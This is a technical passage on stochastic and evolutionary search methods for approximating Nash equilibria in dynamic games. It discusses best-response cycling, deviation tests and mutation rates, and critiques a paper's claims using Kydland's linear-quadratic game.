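In a small game, finding the better plan is easy. At $(-0.9,-0.9)$ with $b=0.1$, player 1 gains by switching to any $u$ between about 0.58 and 1.22. A random draw between $-1$ and $1$ lands in that range 21% of the time, so five draws are usually enough. Player 2 then follows player 1, and further adjustments lead both to $(1,1)$.

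The odds of randomly finding a better plan fall quickly when many controls have to change together. Suppose the players play ten stages of this game, and player 1's cost includes a large penalty for changing its control from one stage to the next. Switching only some of the controls to the other side of the hump then raises its cost. Ten random draws all land in the right range about once in 6.6 million tries, and most of those plans would still be too uneven to lower the cost. Crossover and mutation cannot easily build a better plan in steps, because the intermediate plans are worse than the one player 1 already has. Drawing smooth plans instead of independent controls would help a lot, but it requires knowing something about the game.

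Repeated best responses may fail to converge even when each one is exact. Suppose player 1 chooses $u$ to minimise $(u+2v)^2$ and player 2 chooses $v$ to minimise $(v-u)^2$. The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$. But player 1's best response is $-2v$ and player 2's is $u$, so every round doubles the controls and reverses their sign. If the controls must stay between $-1$ and $1$, they end up alternating between those two limits forever.

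One way round this is to search for the profile with the smallest total deviation gain. In this game the total is $(u+2v)^2+(v-u)^2$, which has a single minimum of zero at $(0,0)$, so an ordinary optimiser finds it easily. The total is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else, so it can also be used to check whether the search has succeeded. But each evaluation needs a global best response for every player, and if an inner search misses a profitable deviation, a profile can wrongly appear to be an equilibrium.

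In *Stochastic Search Methods for Nash Equilibrium Approximation in Simulation-Based Games*, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2008) present a convergent algorithm that applies simulated annealing at more than one level. Simulated annealing is a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point, but less often as the search goes on. Guarantees for such methods usually hold only as the number of steps grows without limit, so they don't bound the error after an hour of running. Rezaee gives no convergence guarantee, either in the limit or after a finite number of steps.

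Coevolution can also lose an equilibrium it has already found. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, study when two populations that have reached an equilibrium stay there. They prove that an algorithm of the type they study is never stable if mutation is too strong, and derive limits on the mutation rate below which it is very likely to keep the equilibrium for a long time. Their results do not transfer directly to continuous controls or to algorithms that always keep the best plan, but they suggest that the mutation rate should be chosen carefully. If each of a car's 40 controls has a 0.2 chance of changing, about one copied plan in 7,500 stays unchanged, compared with about two in three at a rate of 0.01.

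Keeping the best plan is more complicated in a game than in ordinary optimisation, because a plan that was best against the opponents' old plans may be poor against their new ones. An algorithm therefore has to score its stored plans again whenever the opponents change their plans.

The populations in a genetic algorithm may converge to a point that is not a Nash equilibrium, so the result still needs a deviation test. *Coevolutionary Genetic Algorithms for Establishing Nash Equilibrium in Symmetric Cournot Games* (Protopapas, Battaglia and Kosmatopoulos, 2010) covers games in which firms choose how much to produce. Some genetic algorithms for these games converge to the perfectly competitive outcome instead of the Nash equilibrium.

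Son and Baldick found that simple coevolution converged poorly, so they proposed their hybrid version. In *Finding Nash Equilibrium Point of Nonlinear Non-cooperative Games using Coevolutionary Strategies*, Razi, Haidarian Shahri and Rahimi Kian disagree that a hybrid is necessary. They run a complete evolutionary search for each player's best response in every round, and stop when no player can improve. This method found the equilibrium in a few rounds in a one-stage game where each player's payoff rises and falls like a sine wave, with many local optima.

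The two results are compatible. Razi and colleagues put much more work into each best response than simple coevolution does, so they come closer to the exact deviation test. Their success is the best evidence here that evolutionary search can get past local optima. But it comes from one small game in which each player chooses a single number, so we can infer little from it about plans with dozens of controls.

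### The evidence from dynamic games

Rezaee claims that evolutionary algorithms are less likely to get trapped in local equilibria. Testing this would require a game with such traps and a count of how often each method ends in one. Neither of the paper's two examples provides this.

One example is the linear-quadratic game with three players and three stages mentioned in the first section. Under the usual assumptions on the costs, every local equilibrium of such a game is also a Nash equilibrium. Rezaee reports that random mutation helped the particle swarm avoid local equilibria in this game, but it is more likely that the swarm without mutation had stopped too early, at a point that was not even a local equilibrium.

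The other example is a two-player game that Rezaee attributes to the economist Finn Kydland and describes as having non-quadratic objectives. The paper does not print its equations. Ozyildirim writes out a game taken from Kydland's 1975 work, with two players and two periods. Player $i$ maximises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{2}\Big[(1-x_{1t}-x_{2t})\,x_{it}-\tfrac12u_{it}^2\Big],\qquad x_{it}=x_{i,t-1}+u_{it}.$$

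The dynamics are linear and the payoffs quadratic. Razi and colleagues' example of a "nonlinear" dynamic game has the same form. Rezaee may have used a different version, but if it was this one, both examples are linear-quadratic. Each player's payoff here is concave in that player's own controls, so in this game too, every local equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

It is still a useful check that an algorithm works at all. Ozyildirim started both players at 0.1, where the exact open-loop controls are 0.1842 in the first period and 0.0368 in the second. The genetic algorithm matched them to four decimal places after about 1,500 generations with 50 plans per player. A classical solver would find them in one step because the first-order conditions are linear.

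To support the claim about nonlinear games, one could run the algorithms on the game with $x=u^2$, where every equilibrium is known, and then on longer versions with linked stages. A fair comparison would give a local solver with random restarts the same computing time. It would also use a separate global method to measure how much each player could gain by deviating, since an algorithm whose own search misses a better plan will wrongly show no gain.

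### The claim that dynamic programming failed

In the three-player game, Rezaee's dynamic programming solution sometimes failed the Nash test, while the evolutionary solutions passed more reliably. The paper also reports that the two kinds of solution closely matched. Players gain nearly the same amount by deviating from nearly identical plans, so at least where the solutions matched, the dynamic programming solution must have failed by only a small margin.

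The mismatch between feedback and open-loop strategies described earlier could produce this pattern, because the evolutionary algorithm searches for an open-loop equilibrium and dynamic programming finds a feedback one.

In Kydland's game, the correct feedback solution fails the test by a small margin. From a starting value of 0.1, dynamic programming gives feedback controls of about 0.193 and 0.030, compared with 0.184 and 0.037 for the open-loop equilibrium. If player 2's feedback controls are held fixed as numbers, player 1 can raise its payoff by about 0.0002, or 0.1%. The two solutions differ by less than 0.01 in each control, which is about the accuracy Rezaee reports for the particle swarm in the Kydland example. If that example used this game, the swarm was not accurate enough to distinguish the two equilibria reliably.

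For the three-player game, this explanation remains a conjecture. Rezaee does not report how large the failures were, and rounding or a programming error could also have caused them. Repeating the test with the other players' rules held fixed would show whether the dynamic programming solution was at fault.
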